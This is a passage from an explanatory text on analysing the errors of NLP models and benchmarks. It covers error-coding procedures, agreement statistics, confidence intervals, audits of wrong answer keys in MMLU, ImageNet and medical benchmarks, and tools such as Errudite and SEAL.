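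Some right answers have poor support. Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021), in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, built a program to check answers to factual questions. A question-answering model selects an answer from a text, and the program checks whether the sentence containing the answer supports it. The researchers then read 100 of the program's apparent errors on each of three datasets. In 42 of the TriviaQA errors and 23 of the Natural Questions errors, the program had rejected an answer that matched the gold label, and the researchers agreed with the rejection.

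One of the questions was who developed the central processing unit. The model answered John von Neumann, which matched the gold label, so an accuracy score counts the answer as correct. But the sentence the answer came from said only that von Neumann had distributed a paper called "First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC", and did not mention a processing unit.

The figures of 42 and 23 don't measure how often right answers lack support, because they come from a sample of the checker's errors, not of right answers. They also don't show how the model arrived at von Neumann's name. A right answer is even harder to learn from when the model outputs only a label.

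Reading the errors can suggest that a model uses a shortcut but can't establish it. The researcher has to follow up with a count, such as splitting the score by the direction of the cue, or change the items and test again. Allaway's lecture gives an example of a count from a later study with McKeown. Models had to say whether new information strengthened a conclusion, weakened it or had no effect. The researchers tested whether models tended to answer "weakens" when the new information contained "not". They used only items on which "weakens" was wrong, so that correct uses of "weakens" couldn't create a correlation. With two of the three prompts, GPT-4o never wrongly answered "weakens", so no correlation could be calculated.

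### A procedure for reading errors

Researchers differ in the details, but a sound analysis has roughly these steps:

1. **Draw a random sample of mismatches**, and another of matches. The most striking errors show what can happen, but not how often it happens.
2. **Hide which answer is the gold label**, where possible. Show the two answers in random order and have the reader choose the better one before learning where each came from. This doesn't work if the format gives the source away, for example when the model writes a paragraph and the gold label is one word.
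3. **Ask who is at fault, and then why.** The model, the gold label or the scoring rule may be responsible, and sometimes nobody can tell. Keep the two questions separate, because readers may agree that a model is wrong but disagree about the reason.
4. **Draft the categories on a pilot sample.** Start with free notes on each item, then group similar notes together.
5. **Write a codebook.** Give every category a definition, an example and a rule for items that also fit another category.
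6. **Have at least two people code a fresh sample independently.** The categories were made to fit the pilot items, so agreement on those items would probably be too high.
7. **Measure agreement** before the readers discuss their differences.
8. **Report the counts with intervals**, including the number of items that nobody could decide.

The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, calculated as before but with the readers' rate of agreement in place of accuracy. Suppose two readers each attribute 80% of the mismatches to the model and 20% to the label. If they did so at random in these proportions, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the items. If they actually agree on 84%, which sounds high, kappa is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5, only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

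### Reviews that every classifier got wrong

de Andrade, Cunha and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Hardest Errors of Contextual Embedding Based Classifiers*, followed most of these steps. They wanted to know why programs that classify reviews as positive or negative still fail on some of them, although the best programs score around 90%. They used product reviews from Amazon and two collections of short texts from film reviews, PangMovie and VaderMovie. The Amazon labels came from the customers' own ratings, with one or two stars counting as negative and four or five as positive.

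They fine-tuned BERT on each dataset and gave its numerical representations of the reviews to four other classifiers. They then drew 60 reviews per dataset at random from those that all five classifiers got wrong, reasoning that a review must be hard if such different methods all miss it. But the classifiers may simply have shared BERT's weaknesses, since all five depended on its representations and scored within about half a point of one another on each dataset for which the paper compares them.

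The team drafted its categories on a pilot sample of 15 reviews, revised them on 15 more from each dataset, and excluded all of these reviews from the final samples. Four readers from computer science and four from linguistics each read 90 reviews, and each review had four readers, two from each field. The readers marked who had misclassified the text (the model, the human or "I don't know") and chose one of six reasons why.

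| Reason | Example given to the readers |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm | "Final verdict: you've seen it all before." |
| Ambivalence | "Expensive but won't oxidize metal. Maybe better than soap" |
| Too little in the text to go on | "Big biggg large shoes as expected and loose fitting" |
| Wrong prediction despite clear cues | "A film of precious increments artfully camouflaged as everyday activities" |
| Wrong label in the dataset | "Rope completely broke off after a couple of months" (labeled positive) |
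| None of the above | |

The readers could see which label was the gold label, which may have influenced their judgments. It's hard to say in which direction, because a reader who trusts datasets will hesitate to blame the label, while one who expects many errors may blame it too readily.

| Dataset | Model at fault | Label at fault | Don't know, or no consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 30 (50%) | 20 (33%) | 10 (17%) |
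| PangMovie | 39 (65%) | 10 (17%) | 11 (18%) |
| VaderMovie | 47 (78%) | 4 (7%) | 9 (15%) |

The finding that a third of the Amazon labels were wrong applies only to reviews that all five classifiers missed. A wrong label can make five good classifiers "fail" together, so these reviews are bound to contain far more wrong labels than the whole dataset. It's also debatable whether the labels were wrong in the usual sense. A customer whose rope broke may still have given it four stars because it was cheap, or may have clicked on the wrong star.

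The reasons for the errors differed between products and films. In the Amazon reviews, ambivalence was the most common reason, at 30% (the paper's introduction gives 40%), and there was almost no sarcasm. In the film reviews, sarcasm accounted for more than 23% of the errors. De Andrade and colleagues suggest that customers assess a product feature by feature and like some but not others, whereas people reviewing films use more figurative language.

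They call sarcasm the main reason for errors in VaderMovie, but a larger share of those errors, 36.7%, fell under "wrong prediction despite clear cues". That category does little to explain why the model failed, so they had readers sort its 52 reviews again by ten features of language. In this second sorting, comparisons and contrasts accounted for over half of the Amazon errors, and missing knowledge of people, films or events for a third of those in VaderMovie. In PangMovie, idioms and newly coined expressions together made up 37.6%. These percentages come from only 14, 22 and 16 reviews, so they are little more than suggestions for further study.

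A more serious problem is that nobody read a sample of correctly classified reviews. A quarter of all film reviews may be sarcastic, in which case BERT had no special difficulty with sarcasm. The study describes what the missed reviews are like, but it can't show why the classifiers missed them. A good follow-up would be to rewrite the sarcastic reviews in literal language and see whether the predictions change.

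### When the scoring rule is at fault

Readers in the review study didn't have to consider the scoring rule, because a prediction of "positive" or "negative" either matches the label or doesn't. With longer answers, the rule can cause many of the mismatches. In *Automating Governing Knowledge Commons and Contextual Integrity (GKC-CI) Privacy Policy Annotations*, Chanenson, Pickering and Apthorpe (2023) trained language models to mark phrases in privacy policies, such as those that specify who receives a user's data. Their best model, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, marked exactly the same words as the human experts on 90.65% of 9,252 test items.

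Two experts then read 37 mismatches in which the model and the original expert had marked different things. They wrote a codebook together, coded all 37 items independently, and agreed with a kappa of 0.87.

| Verdict | Mismatches |
|---|---|
| The two answers were equivalent | 19 |
| The expert's label was wrong | 9 |
| The model was wrong | 9 |

The equivalent answers differed by at most an article or an adjective. For most of the wrong labels, the expert had marked too many or too few words, and the model's version was better. The model was wrong in only nine of the 37 mismatches. In six of those, it had found part of the right phrase but left out words that changed the meaning.

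Even so, Chanenson and colleagues calculate that giving the model credit for the equivalent and better answers would raise its accuracy by just 0.29 points. They conclude that 90.65% is a conservative estimate. They are probably right, but they can't say how conservative it is, because nobody coded about 828 of the model's roughly 865 mismatches. They would have learned more about the overall accuracy by reading a random sample of 60 from all 865 than by reading every mismatch in one small group.

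### How many errors to read

Samples of 60 or 100 errors are common because reading is slow. They are large enough to reveal that a cause is common, but too small to measure it precisely. When k of n sampled errors belong to a category and p = k/n, a standard 95% interval for its true share (the Wilson interval, with z = 1.96) is:

[ p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

The readers attributed 20 of the 60 Amazon errors, or 33%, to the label. This formula gives an interval of about 23% to 46%. For VaderMovie, where they attributed 4 errors to the label, the interval is about 3% to 16%. The intervals don't overlap, which is good evidence that the datasets differ. But ambivalence (30% of the Amazon errors) and wrong predictions despite clear cues (25%) are only about three reviews apart, so another sample could easily reverse their order.

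A sample can also miss a category entirely. If a cause is behind a share q of all errors, the chance that it appears in none of n sampled errors is (1 − q)ⁿ. In a sample of 60, a cause behind 4.9% of all errors has a 5% chance of being missed. A cause that nobody saw in 60 errors may therefore still account for about one error in twenty. For a sample of n errors, the share that has a 5% chance of being missed is approximately 3/n.

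| Errors read | Interval when a third fall in a category | Largest plausible share of an unseen category |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 19% to 51% | 9.5% |
| 60 | 23% to 46% | 4.9% |
| 150 | 26% to 41% | 2.0% |
| 300 | 28% to 39% | 1.0% |

Halving the width of a confidence interval requires reading about four times as many errors. To read more than a few hundred, researchers usually need help from software, which has its own problems.

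The formula assumes that the sample is a small part of all the errors. VaderMovie had only 85 reviews that every classifier missed, and the readers saw 60 of them. The readers' counts therefore describe those 85 reviews nearly twice as precisely as the formula implies. But researchers usually want to know about errors the model would make on new reviews, and for those the formula's wider interval is right.

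### Are the categories subjective?

Error categories depend on who reads the errors, but accuracy also depends on people's judgments, because people choose the gold labels. The people who voted on SNLI's labels had not seen any model's predictions, whereas the people who read a model's errors have often built the model and look better if the label or the scoring rule turns out to be wrong. The best protection against this bias is to hide from readers which answer is the gold label.

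Agreement figures help to answer the objection, but they can be misread. The abstract by de Andrade and colleagues gives 81.7% agreement on the reasons that readers chose for the Amazon reviews. This means that one reason got more votes than any other on 49 of the 60 reviews, not that readers agreed with one another 81.7% of the time. Two votes out of four were enough if the other two readers disagreed with each other.

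Agreement of this kind often happens by chance. If four readers each picked one of the six reasons at random, one reason would get more votes than any other in 846 of the 6⁴ = 1,296 possible combinations, or 65%. The reported 81.7% is therefore less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

Other figures from the same study are more convincing. At least three of the four readers agreed on who was at fault in 49 of the 60 Amazon reviews, and all four agreed in 33. Random choice among the three options would have produced about 20 and 2. The computer scientists and the linguists also gave similar answers, so the verdicts don't seem to reflect the habits of one field.

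High agreement shows that other people using the same codebook would probably sort the errors similarly, but not that the categories are right or that they identify causes. Four readers can agree that a review is sarcastic even though the classifier failed because of an unusual word. Two experts who wrote a codebook together, as in the privacy study, may also agree because they share mistaken assumptions.

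Low agreement is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that the definitions are vague, that the readers are applying clear definitions badly, or that the items really are ambiguous. Babarczy, Carroll and Sampson (2006), in *Definitional, personal, and mechanical constraints on part of speech annotation performance*, tried to separate the first two explanations experimentally. They found that even analysts who knew the tagging scheme very well were limited more by their ability to follow it than by imprecise definitions. A longer codebook will therefore not always help, and more practice or a second reader may help more.

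It also matters which categories the readers confuse. For their seven types of error, Chen, Choi and Durrett had an agreement of 0.78 by Fleiss's kappa, which allows more than two readers, and most of their disagreements were between similar types. For example, one reader might say an annotation was wrong where another said the model's answer merely overlapped with it. Merging those two types would raise agreement but hide whether the label or the scoring rule needed fixing.

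Some disagreements should remain in the results. One of the Amazon reviews reads "They are ok except. The fitted pops off." The four readers couldn't agree on a reason for the error because the customer was satisfied with part of the product and annoyed by the rest, but the dataset allows only "positive" or "negative".

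## Deciding whether the model or the gold label is wrong

Wrong labels are more common among mismatches than in the rest of a benchmark, as they were among the Amazon reviews that every classifier missed. This happens because a correct answer to a wrongly labeled item is always a mismatch, and a good model seldom disagrees with a correct label. Anyone who finds wrong labels among the mismatches therefore has to work out what they imply about the rest of the benchmark.

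### How strongly wrong labels gather

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on ImageNet, a benchmark in which a program names the object in a photograph. Two groups have relabeled the 50,000 images in its validation set, so Guo could count the wrong labels in any selection of them. By the newer relabeling, 11.1% of all the original labels were wrong. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, the figure was 61%. A short formula connects the two:

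θ = π × c / f

Here π is the share of all items with wrong labels, f is the share of all items that the models fail, θ is the share of failed items with wrong labels, and c is the share of wrongly labeled items that the models fail. All 66 classifiers failed on the same 3.8% of the images, so c = θf/π = 0.61 × 0.038 / 0.111, or about 21%. By the same arithmetic, they all failed on only 1.7% of the correctly labeled images, so a unanimous failure was about 12 times as likely when the label was wrong.

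A single network, ResNet-50, failed on about a quarter of the images, and 28% of those had wrong labels, which gives a c of about 63%. Requiring more models to fail therefore raises θ, the share of selected labels that are wrong, but lowers c, the share of all wrong labels that are selected.

Few of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong were also simply hard. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects, so a classifier could reasonably have picked a different one. Only 11% showed a single, correctly labeled object.

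The formula applies to any benchmark, but these numbers come from images and may not hold for text. The effect can disappear even in image benchmarks. To build ImageNet-A, researchers kept photographs that a classifier had failed on, then had people select the clear ones with a single object. In a sample that Guo had relabeled, 10% of the labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole.

In language tasks too, the share of wrong labels depends on the model. Hedges are expressions such as "kind of" and "I guess", which speakers use to avoid committing themselves fully. Paige, Soubki and colleagues (2024), in *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives*, marked the hedges in transcripts of people retelling a Road Runner cartoon, then tested how well language models found them. A fine-tuned BERT did much better than GPT-4o with a few examples in its prompt. When the researchers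 read 100 errors from each, they blamed the gold label for 34 of BERT's but only 9 of GPT-4o's. (Their full count by category gives 8.)

Both models were scored against the same labels, but GPT-4o made more errors of its own. The published scores imply that it made about 3.6 errors for each one by BERT. If the same wrong labels counted against both models, the labels behind 34% of BERT's errors would account for about 9% of GPT-4o's, which is almost exactly what the researchers found. This supports the earlier arithmetic, in which the same bad labels made up a larger share of a better model's mismatches.

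Those 34 wrong labels turned up even though a second person had coded a tenth of the transcripts and agreed almost perfectly with the first (kappa = 0.985).

### Audits of text benchmarks

The most reliable way to estimate how many labels are wrong is to check a random sample of items, regardless of how models answered them. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) did this for MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Fourteen experts checked 100 random questions per subject, tracing them to their original source where they could. More than 9% of the 5,700 questions in the resulting dataset, MMLU-Redux, had an error. After adjusting for subject size, the researchers estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty.

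Not all of these questions have a wrong key, as an exam question's gold label is often called. The experts also looked for unclear questions, unclear options, and questions with no correct option or several. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that the reader never sees. A logic question treats (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as incorrect, although they are equivalent. Faults are also much more common in some subjects than in others. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions had a fault and nearly a third had a wrong key, perhaps because a program misread the textbook the questions came from.

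Checking 5,700 questions by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers often use models' answers to select which questions to check. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric Vance gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, and it differed from the key. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these cases. The key was wrong in all 63, and the models' answer was right in 61 of them.

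One question is what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the answer key, both fall. The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is right, because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

At least 91% of the keys selected this way were wrong, but the search missed most of the known errors. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys among these questions, and on only 34 of them did all 12 models give the same answer and differ from the original key. On the other 51 (60%), at least one model gave the original answer or the models' answers differed from each other.

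The overlap also gives a rough estimate of the total number of wrong keys. Suppose that the experts and the models searched the same questions and caught errors independently. The models caught 34 of the 85 errors known from MMLU-Redux, or 40%, so the 63 they exposed should be about 40% of all the wrong keys. That makes about 158, compared with the 114 that the two searches found in total. The true number is probably higher, since glaring errors are easier for both experts and models to catch.

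Models share many of their errors, so a key isn't necessarily wrong when they agree on a different answer. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), a study of questions about images, reports that when two of its models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have done so in 26% to 27%. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examines medical questions on which eight candidate answers from language models all agreed. On three benchmarks, the shared answer contradicted the key in 13% to 22% of cases, and on a harder one, MedXpertQA, in 79%. If the key were wrong every time this happened on MedXpertQA, about 23% of all its keys would be wrong, which seems unlikely. A unanimous answer that contradicts the key is strong evidence against it only when the models are very good at that kind of question.

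A statistical screen can find suspect questions without requiring every model to fail. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, 2025) describes one that assumes all the questions in a benchmark measure a single ability. If so, models that do well overall should also do better on each question. Suppose 5% of the strongest models match the answer key on some question, compared with 25% of the weakest. A wrong key could produce this pattern, because strong models agree on the right answer while weak ones sometimes match the key by luck.

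Truong and colleagues used three statistics of this kind to choose questions for experts to review. On nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions were faulty. The 84% figure is the best result, not the average, and it doesn't measure how many faulty questions went unflagged. A sound question could also break the pattern if it tests a different skill from the rest.

Very difficult benchmarks have the highest rates of faulty items. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, which experts wrote to challenge the best models. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on items whose question or answer had been wrong. If the models' scores on the other items hardly changed, these gains imply that about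 a quarter of the items had a wrong question or answer. The other revisions probably changed notation or the worked solution.

Few people can check such questions, and their creators had kept only those that leading models failed. By Guo's formula, this filtering raises the share of questions with wrong gold answers. FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, also contained many errors. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

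In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) audited medical questions with a comparison group. They gave 12 models 3,076 questions from four benchmarks. All 12 missed 107 of them, and on 94 of those, at least eight models gave the same answer. Another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then judged the answer keys without seeing the 12 models' answers. It chose its own answer before rating each key, and a second reviewer tried to defend every key it rejected. The table counts only the objections that survived this review.

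| Questions | Checked | Key wrong or outdated | Another answer equally defensible | Ambiguous or flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 models missed | 107 | 19 | 22 | 24 |
| The four best models disagreed | 445 | 6 | 15 | 39 |
| All 12 models solved | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The auditor, a language model, objected to 61% of the questions that every model missed, but it called only 18 answer keys plainly wrong and one outdated. Most of the other objections concerned questions with more than one reasonable answer. The auditor may share mistakes with the models that missed these questions, so Nananukul and Kejriwal released the questions for clinicians to review.

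### Wrong keys that the model matches

A researcher who corrects the keys only where the model disagreed with them will overestimate the model's accuracy. If a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and a model matches the key on 920, any of those 920 answers that match a wrong key will still be counted as correct.

| | Key right | Key wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model matches the key | 900 | 20 | 920 |
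| Model differs from the key | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The researcher reads the 80 mismatches and finds that the model was right on 30 of them. The other 20 wrong keys are among the 920 matches, where the model gave the same wrong answer as the key. The model therefore answered 900 + 30 = 930 questions correctly, or 93%. Correcting only the mismatches would raise its score from 92% to 95%, which is too high because it still counts those 20 wrong answers as correct.

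If you check only the mismatches, every correction raises the score, because it turns a wrong answer into a right one. The corrected score is too high by the share of questions on which the model matches a wrong key, which is two points in this example. The model's answers differ from 60% of the wrong keys here, close to the 63% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet's wrong labels.

A model can match a wrong gold label by luck, because it shares a misconception with the person who wrote the question, or because it saw the benchmark in training. Gema and colleagues found that some models did at least as well on faulty law and formal logic questions as on sound ones, and they suggest memorization as the reason.

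To correct for these cases, someone has to read a random sample of matches. In the example, about 2.2% of the matches have a wrong key, so about a quarter of 60-match samples would contain no wrong keys. The medical auditors checked 60 of the 1,448 questions that every model had solved and objected to none. With a sample of that size, as many as 70 of the 1,448 could still be faulty.

How readers check a model's answer also affects whether they judge it right. In *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth*, Ding, Botzer and Weninger (2021) asked workers to approve, change or remove links between names in a text and Wikipedia pages. The workers approved the models' links about as often as the gold ones, or more often. The models may have been that good, but people also tend to accept whatever answer they are offered, which Ding and colleagues call the default effect. This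 affects readers less if they choose their own answer before seeing the model's, as the medical auditor did before rating the keys.

Correcting labels from one model's mismatches can also make comparisons unfair. If readers check only model A's mismatches, they will fix the labels that wrongly lowered A's score but leave some of those that wrongly lowered model B's. Paige and colleagues corrected their hedge labels using BERT's errors. BERT's F1, a score that penalizes both missed hedges and false alarms, rose by 1.7 points. GPT-4o's rose by 0.9 points with examples and 4.1 without them, so the procedure didn't consistently favor BERT. Checking the mismatches of all the compared models removes the most obvious unfairness, but it still misses wrong labels that every model matches.

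### Label error and label variation

A label error is a gold label that is wrong by the benchmark's own rules. Label variation occurs when people who understand the rules have good reasons to choose different labels. "He just hits the ground", from the cartoon transcripts, is an example of variation. "Just" is a hedge if it softens the statement, but not if it means hitting the ground is all he does. A listener might tell which is meant from the speaker's stress, but a reader of the transcript can't.

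Asking more people doesn't always show whether the model or the gold label is wrong. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, collected about 50 judgments for each of several hundred inference items. The disagreements persisted as they added more judgments and varied the amount of context. For ChaosNLI, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 labels for each of 3,113 SNLI and MultiNLI items. Models got nearly all the items right when people agreed, but did little better than chance when people were divided.

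So variation between annotators is also common where the model and the gold label disagree, and a reader who expects label errors can easily mistake it for them. Guo found the same for questions about images. Disputed answers, those given by fewer than half of ten annotators, were concentrated among the questions that models got wrong.

The vote alone doesn't distinguish variation from error. A label with 20 votes out of 100 may reflect a reasonable reading or 20 careless clicks, and in a test of knowledge the majority can be wrong. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues had four annotators label 500 MultiNLI items and explain each label. Later, the annotators judged whether each explanation, including their own, supported its label. If the people who had chosen a label no longer accepted any of their explanations for it, the researchers counted the label as an error.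 If two labels for an item each had an explanation that its writer still accepted, they counted the item as showing variation.

Readers of mismatches can use a simpler version of this procedure and record the result as follows.

| Verdict | Example | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Label error | There are 14 bags of cookies, but the gold label is 2 | The old label, the correct one, and the rule or source that settles it |
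| Label variation | Three of five people chose "neutral" for the woman with the umbrella | How many people chose each label, and their reasons |
| Faulty question | The econometrics question without its equation | What is missing or unclear |
| Undecided | A question that needs a specialist | Why the readers couldn't decide, and who might be able to |

Zhai and colleagues set a good example for handling the last row. They kept their 689 uncertain items in the release and noted the source of each item's uncertainty and the kind of expertise needed to resolve it.

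Readers can disagree about what counts as a label error and what counts as variation. ImageNet's two relabelings agree on whether the original label was right for 86% of images, but because most labels count as right in both, they would agree on about 77% by chance, which gives a kappa of only about 0.4. The share of wrong labels is 15.7% in the older relabeling and 11.1% in the newer one. Any count of label errors should therefore come with the rule the readers used and a separate count of the items they regarded as variation.

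### When the ranking is enough

Researchers often use benchmarks only to find out which model is better, and label errors may not change the answer. Moritz Hardt, the subject of Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), has argued that benchmarks are better at ranking models than at measuring them. In *Don't Label Twice* (2024), Dorner and Hardt studied how to use a fixed number of unreliable labels to find the better of two classifiers on a two-label task. They proved that it is better to label as many items as possible once than to label fewer items several times and take the majority vote.

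Errors in the gold labels can leave the ranking of models unchanged. In the simplest case, each item has two possible labels and a share e of the gold labels are wrong at random. A model with true accuracy a then has a measured accuracy of e + (1 − 2e)a. If 5% of the labels are wrong, models with true accuracies of 90% and 92% score 86.0% and 87.8%. Both scores are too low and the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.8, but the better model still ranks first.

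This works because the errors are random, so neither model is more likely to match them. Real models can differ in how often they match wrong keys. The model from the earlier example matches 920 of the 1,000 keys. A second model might match 915, including only 5 of the 50 wrong keys, and answer the other 45 of those questions correctly. Its true score would be 910 + 45 = 955, compared with 930 for the first. The first model leads by 0.5 points on the original keys, but the second leads by 2.5 points once the keys are corrected.

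Reversals this large are probably uncommon. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed all 125 questions the auditors had objected to, every model's accuracy rose by two to three points. The order of the 12 models stayed the same, except that a tie between two of them was broken. On ImageNet-Hard, about a third of the images taken from ImageNet had no correct label, yet correcting the labels moved models in the top ten by at most two places, according to Guo.

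The medical result is a weaker test than it seems. Removing a question that every model missed can't change the models' order, so only the other 60 removals could have had an effect. The auditors also didn't check 1,076 questions on which the four best models did equally well but some of the others differed. Correcting a question's key, instead of removing the question, would also have given credit to the models that had answered it correctly.

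Gema and colleagues report much larger changes in the worst MMLU subjects. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B went from 16th place to first when they removed the faulty questions. But the original ranking covered many more models than the new one, which had only ten. Among those ten, Llama went from eighth to a tie for first with three others. Only 43 questions remained, and the best and worst of the ten models were about three questions apart, so the new order is hardly more trustworthy than the old one.

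A ranking is therefore enough to choose between models when the gap between them is large compared with the likely number of wrong gold labels, but not when the leading models are within a point of one another, as they are on these medical benchmarks.

The ranking of the models is not enough for anyone who needs the score itself, for example to decide whether a model is accurate enough to use or has caught up with people. On MedMCQA, one of the four medical benchmarks, the best models scored 83.8%, which is 6.2 points below the figure for human experts. All 12 models missed the same 4.8% of the questions. If most of the answer keys for those questions are wrong, much of the gap may come from errors in the benchmark.

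Wrong labels are most misleading when researchers want to know how models fail. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) describes an attempt to count one type of reasoning failure in several languages. The program that classified the failures appeared to be biased against weaker models. Much of this effect came from one round of two problems, where two of the nine translations lacked an essential clause. Models had correctly solved the problem they were given, but their answers didn't match the key, and the program recorded reasoning failures where human readers generally did not.

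## Using software and language models to read more errors

Human readers caught those false reasoning failures, but people can read only a small part of a benchmark's output. *Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) looked at ten papers with error analyses and found that each covered between 50 and 200 errors, often less than 5% of the total. Software can sort the rest, but the percentages it reports are unreliable if it sorts the errors incorrectly.

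### From a hunch to a query

Errudite is a program for searching and editing benchmark items. Wu and colleagues demonstrated it on BiDAF, a neural network that answers a question by selecting words from a Wikipedia paragraph. When asked who created the 2005 theme for Doctor Who, BiDAF chose John Debney, who had arranged the theme in 1996. The correct answer was Murray Gold.

An obvious explanation is that BiDAF knew it needed a person but was distracted by the wrong one. Someone reading errors by hand might file this one under "distractor" and move on. In Errudite, the user writes the explanation as a query, and the program applies it to every item, including those the model got right. Wu and colleagues added the conditions one at a time. (An entity here is something like a person, a date or a number.)

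| Items | BiDAF exactly right |
|---|---|
| All | 68% |
| The right answer is an entity | 80% |
| The text also contains another entity of that type | 79% |
| BiDAF's answer is of that type too | 88% |

Wu and colleagues' final condition was that BiDAF's answer share no words with the right one, which left 192 errors, or 5.7% of the total. Anyone who read only those 192 would think the explanation was correct. Wu and colleagues concluded from the table that distractors do BiDAF little harm, because its accuracy is about the same with or without them.

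The table is weaker evidence than that. A correct answer has the right type almost by definition, so the last condition removes only errors, which necessarily raises accuracy. The 80% also includes items with distractors, but the comparison should be with items that have none. If nine-tenths of the entity items contain a distractor, BiDAF must score 89% on the rest for the average to be 80%, and distractors would then lower its accuracy by ten points.

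Errudite can also edit all the items in a group at once. Wu and colleagues replaced BiDAF's wrong answer with a "#" in each of the 192 texts and reran the network. It switched to the right answer in 91 cases and to a different wrong answer in 56, nearly always another entity of the same type. In the other 45, it selected the same place in the text, including the "#".

So the wrong name mattered in almost half of these errors. But deleting a wrong answer helps whenever the right one was the model's second choice, whatever the wrong answer's type. To show that the shared type confuses BiDAF, one would have to make the same edit to errors where the right and wrong answers differ in type, and find that it fixes fewer of them.

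Ten people who had built question-answering systems then tried Errudite for 90 minutes each. Their first task was to reproduce error categories from the paper that introduced BiDAF, which were based on 50 errors sorted by hand. One category was "imprecise answer boundaries", where the model selected slightly too much or too little text. On average, the users rated their accuracy in capturing this category at 4.8 out of 5, but their versions covered anywhere from 13.8% to 45.2% of BiDAF's errors.

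One user counted answers that were off by at most two words at either end and got 22.1%. Another required a word overlap (F1) above 0.7 and got 13.8%. Both definitions are reasonable and precise enough for anyone to repeat. The category is still subjective when it is written as a query, but other people can see which definition the researcher chose.

The users reported about two findings each when they explored freely, and they rated Errudite much easier than their usual methods. The ratings show that they liked the tool, but nobody did the same work without it, so the study doesn't show whether it helped them find more.

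### Groups that nobody asked for

Errudite can test only explanations that somebody has thought of. *SEAL* (Rajani, Liang and colleagues, 2022) is an attempt to automate the earlier step of noticing a pattern. It takes the items on which the model gave the gold label the lowest probability, typically the worst 2%, and groups them by the similarity of the model's internal representations. It then prompts GPT-3 to name what each group has in common.

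GPT-3's names for groups of more than 25 reviews were often too vague to use, such as "customer reviews of products", so SEAL splits large groups until each has fewer than 25. Some of the resulting names are specific, such as "dentist reviews" and "waterfront business reviews". A classifier that was right on 95% of Yelp reviews was right on 88% of the first group and 72% of the second.

There were only 11 waterfront reviews, so an accuracy of 72% means three errors. SEAL also built its groups from errors and then measured accuracy on a set that still contained those errors, so a group will usually score below average even if its name means nothing. The name is a hypothesis, and testing it fairly requires new reviews of waterfront businesses. Even if the result held up, it would show that the classifier does badly on this topic without explaining why.

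SEAL also helped find wrong labels, a use its designers hadn't planned. Some groups had names like "terrible food" although their gold labels were positive. When Rajani and colleagues read the examples in these groups, they found that many of the labels were wrong and the classifier was right.

*Azimuth* (Gauthier-Melançon, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2022), from the software company ServiceNow, takes a more cautious approach. The program tags items by fixed rules rather than naming groups. For example, it tags an item when the sentence has no verb, when the most similar items have a different label, or when a small change in wording alters the prediction. The user filters by tag and reads the matching items. Two people who filter by the same tag get the same items, unlike the users of Errudite, who worked with "imprecise boundaries". However, the tags cover only patterns that someone has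 written a rule for.

These three tools were built when most models produced a label or a few words. Researchers in 2026 more often have a language model read the outputs. UNMASK, the method for testing cues described earlier, follows the same order as Errudite, but a language model proposes the patterns and makes the edits. Other researchers use language models to sort errors into categories or to decide whether an answer is an error.

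### Language models as coders of errors

The simplest way to sort thousands of errors is by keyword. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge*, did this for school English exam items written by language models. A commercial language-model evaluator had rejected 3,556 items and written feedback on each. A program sorted these items into ten categories by searching the feedback for certain words. To check the program's sorting, the researchers had a second language model sort 450 of the items using the same feedback and category definitions.

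The program and the language model agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.27. The program put 90.7% of the rejected multiple-choice items under "distractor quality", meaning the wrong options were badly written, while the language model put 22.0% there. The feedback on a multiple-choice item nearly always discusses the distractors, whatever is wrong with the item, so the program's keyword rule fired almost every time.

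| Finding from the keyword counts | Keyword rule | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice items fail on distractors | 90.7% | 22.0% |
| Fill-in-the-blank items fail on difficulty | 36.0% | 36.7% |
| Items fail on pronunciation and reference skills | 17–22% | 0.7–2% |

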